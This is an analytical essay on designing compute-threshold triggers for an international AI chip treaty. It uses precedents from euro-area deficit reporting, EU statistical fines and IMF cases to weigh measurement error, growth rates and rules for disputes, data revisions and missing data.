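To join the euro, a country had to bring its deficit down to about 3% of GDP. Greece reported a deficit of less than 2% for 1999 and joined in 2001. In 2004, revised figures put the 1999 deficit at 3.4%. The other members did not reopen the decision, since removing a country from a currency union would have been far more disruptive than refusing it entry. A figure needs to be more reliable when it triggers something the parties cannot undo.

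Greece's deficit figures were wrong again in 2009. The forecast for that year rose from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5% after a change of government, and the final figure was above 15%. Andreas Georgiou, who became head of the statistical office in 2010, later faced criminal charges for allegedly inflating the deficit figure. Greek courts eventually cleared him of that but convicted him of failing to get his board's approval for the figures. A statistician whose figures trigger painful obligations may need protection for years after publishing them.

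Besides strengthening Eurostat's auditing powers, the EU made false figures punishable. Since 2011, the European Commission has been able to investigate a euro-area government that may have misrepresented its deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence, and to recommend a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP. The governments in the EU's Council decide whether to impose it. They fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had understated its health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over the province of Salzburg's debts.

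Such fines could help by giving honest governments a reason to check whether their provinces or ministries are hiding data centres. They would probably not deter a great power. A fine of 0.2% of American GDP would be roughly $60 billion, but nobody could force the American government to pay it.

The deficit rule is also less automatic than it looks. In November 2003 the Council halted proceedings against France and Germany, whose deficits were above 3%. The EU later made it harder for governments to block fines. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission proposes for a euro-area country's excessive deficit takes effect unless a large majority votes against it. But in 2016 the Commission itself recommended cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal. In all these cases the deficit figures were not in serious dispute, but governments did not want the consequences.

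A compute treaty should therefore state the heavier duties in its text and make them start on the date of the certificate, without a vote. Governments could still refuse to comply, but they would have to do so openly.

### A threshold and a measurement error

Even an honest count has some error. Suppose readings of a state's stock follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard error of 10%, so that about two thirds of readings are within 10% of the truth. If the threshold is T and the state's true stock is 0.95T, the standard error is 0.095T. A reading above T then requires an upward error of more than 0.05T, or about 0.53 standard errors, which happens about 30% of the time.

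A treaty could protect such states by activating the trigger only when the reading exceeds 1.1645T. A state exactly at T would then set it off 5% of the time, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre.

| True stock | Chance of a reading above T | Chance of a reading above 1.1645T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95T | 30% | 1% |
| T | 50% | 5% |
| 1.1T | 82% | 28% |
| 1.2T | 95% | 62% |
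| 1.3T | 99% | 85% |

The margin almost eliminates false alarms for the state at 0.95T, but the state at 1.1T now avoids setting off the trigger 72% of the time. A government that understates its figures benefits even more. If a state at 1.2T can lower the certifier's readings by 10% on average, its chance of setting off the trigger falls from 62% to about 22%.

Frequent readings make a false trigger more likely. If the certifier takes 12 monthly readings with unrelated errors, a state whose true figure is 0.95T has a 99% chance of at least one reading above T in a year. In practice that chance would be lower, because the same operators would tend to be missing each month and the errors would be less independent. Even so, a single reading above T is weak evidence that the state has exceeded it.

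Averaging helps if the errors are unrelated. The average of three monthly readings has a standard error of about 5.8%, so the treaty could lower the trigger to 1.095T and still give a state at T only a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of catching a state at 1.1T would rise from 28% to 53%. Averaging does not correct for a data centre missing from all three readings.

The treaty could also use two levels. A reading above T would lead to an inspection, which an honest state can tolerate. The heavier duties would start only after a reading above the second, higher level. If the inspection cut the standard error to 3%, the higher level could fall to 1.049T. A state at 1.1T would then have a reading above that level about 94% of the time.

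### The cost of waiting

While the certifier improves its figure, the state keeps buying chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, capacity grows by a factor of:

- 2.5^1.5 ≈ 4 in 18 months, the IMF's outer limit for a member's reply to the Managing Director's letter on a suspected data breach;
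- 2.5^5.33 ≈ 130 in the 64 months between the IMF's finding of breach against Argentina and the end of its censure.

If a certifier expected a case to take 18 months and wanted to finish before a state reached T, it would have to open the case when the state had a quarter of T.

A national stock may grow at a different rate. The 2.5-fold figure describes the largest machines of their time, while a national total also includes small clusters and old chips and excludes scrapped ones. Export controls or a lack of electricity can slow its growth. A small country's stock can triple in a month when one large site opens. China's official total grew 2.46-fold in the year to September 2026, very close to 2.5, but one year of data from one country cannot show whether national stocks generally grow at that rate.

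Growth is also unlikely to continue at this pace for five years. A state that started with one million H100-equivalents would end up with 130 million, which would need 182 gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Newer chips need less power for the same performance, but the power requirement is still a reason not to treat the factor of 130 as a forecast. Long cases would be a problem even with slower growth, because at 1.5-fold a year a stock nearly doubles in 18 months and grows about ninefold in 64 months.

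At the same growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a state's stock takes only about two months to grow from T to 1.1645T. If a certifier spends six months halving its standard error, the stock grows by 58% in the meantime, far more than the error it was trying to reduce. Quick, approximate readings with a follow-up inspection therefore seem better than one slow, careful count.

A trigger can also depend on planned compute. For the EU's compute threshold, Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, before training starts. A treaty could similarly count chips that a state's operators have ordered for delivery within six months. The duties would begin before the chips arrived and lapse if the operators cancelled the orders. But governments may find it easier to disguise an order than a building full of chips.

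### Choosing the rules of the trigger

Four rules would largely determine how a state could exploit the trigger, and how much an honest state could suffer from a mistake.

| Rule | What a dishonest state gains without it | What an honest state risks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply during a dispute | Time to expand while it appeals | Months of unnecessary restrictions |
| A set procedure for revised data | A chance to correct a false total without consequence | New duties after a genuine correction |
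| Frozen definitions | A lower total through a change of unit | Duties under an outdated definition |
| Adverse presumption for missing data | A lower total through silence | Duties for chips it does not have |

Whether duties should apply during a dispute depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose that letting a state above the threshold escape the duties for six months is ten times as harmful as restricting a state below it for the same period. Applying the duties at once is then better if the chance that the state is above the threshold exceeds one in eleven. The factor of ten is a guess, and a government that expects to be subject to the duties would choose a lower one.

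Before the final decision, a state should have to take only steps that it can reverse if it wins its appeal, such as admitting inspectors or postponing a training run. Destroying chips or revealing the location of a secret site should wait until after the decision, because neither can be undone.

When a state honestly raises an old total from 960,000 to 1,040,000, the new duties should start on the date of the correction. Backdating them would put the state in breach for a period when it reasonably believed it was below the threshold, and would discourage other states from correcting their figures. If the government knew the old total was false, it should also have to hand over its training records for the whole period.

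Downward revisions need a stricter test, or states near the threshold would keep moving in and out of the heavier category. A treaty could release a state from that category only after two successive readings below 0.85T. If the standard error is 10% and the errors in the two readings are unrelated, a state truly at T would pass this test less than 1% of the time.

Argentina's securities show why the treaty has to freeze its definitions. Suppose the technical body adopts a new unit that takes account of memory, and a state's stock of 1,020,000 old units becomes 970,000 new ones. If the threshold stays at one million, the state leaves the heavier category without retiring any chips. The English court's method would lower this state's threshold to about 951,000 (one million × 970,000 / 1,020,000), which would keep the state in that category.

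But this method preserves any flaw in the old unit, because a state's position never depends on the new one. A reasonable compromise would be to publish totals in both units for two years, with each state's obligations still based on the old unit. The parties would then switch to the new unit on a fixed date, with one new threshold for everyone. They should choose that threshold before seeing which states it would release.

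The trigger could be a state's rank instead of a fixed number. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since better algorithms gradually make any fixed level obsolete. A treaty could similarly place the heavier duties on, say, the five states with the largest chip stocks. But each state's obligations would then depend on the accuracy of the others' figures. If the state in fourth place hid enough chips to fall to sixth, the state in sixth would move up to fifth and take on duties because another state lied. A fixed number with regular reviews seems safer for states.

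The adverse presumption has the closest parallel in IMF lending. A borrower that does not supply the figures for an instalment normally does not get the money, so withholding them brings an immediate penalty. Presuming that uncounted chips exist would penalise withholding in a similar way under a compute treaty. The certifier should publish how it calculated the ceiling from the electricity supply and lower it within days of an inspection, so that a state with large ordinary data centres can quickly clear itself. The presumption determines only a state's legal category, and a government that refuses to let inspectors count its chips may still refuse them once the heavier duties apply.

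Suppose the threshold is one million chips and a ministry declares 960,000 for the end of February. Using the operators' returns, the certifier estimates 1,060,000 with a standard error of 10%, which is enough to trigger an inspection but not the heavier duties. By mid-April, inspectors have raised the estimate to 1,080,000 and cut the standard error to 3%. With that smaller error, the heavier duties apply above 1,049,000, so they start the same day, even though the state appeals. If the state's stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, it already has about 1.2 million chips. After 21 months, which is how long Senegal's case had been pending since the auditors' report, it would have about 5.4 million.
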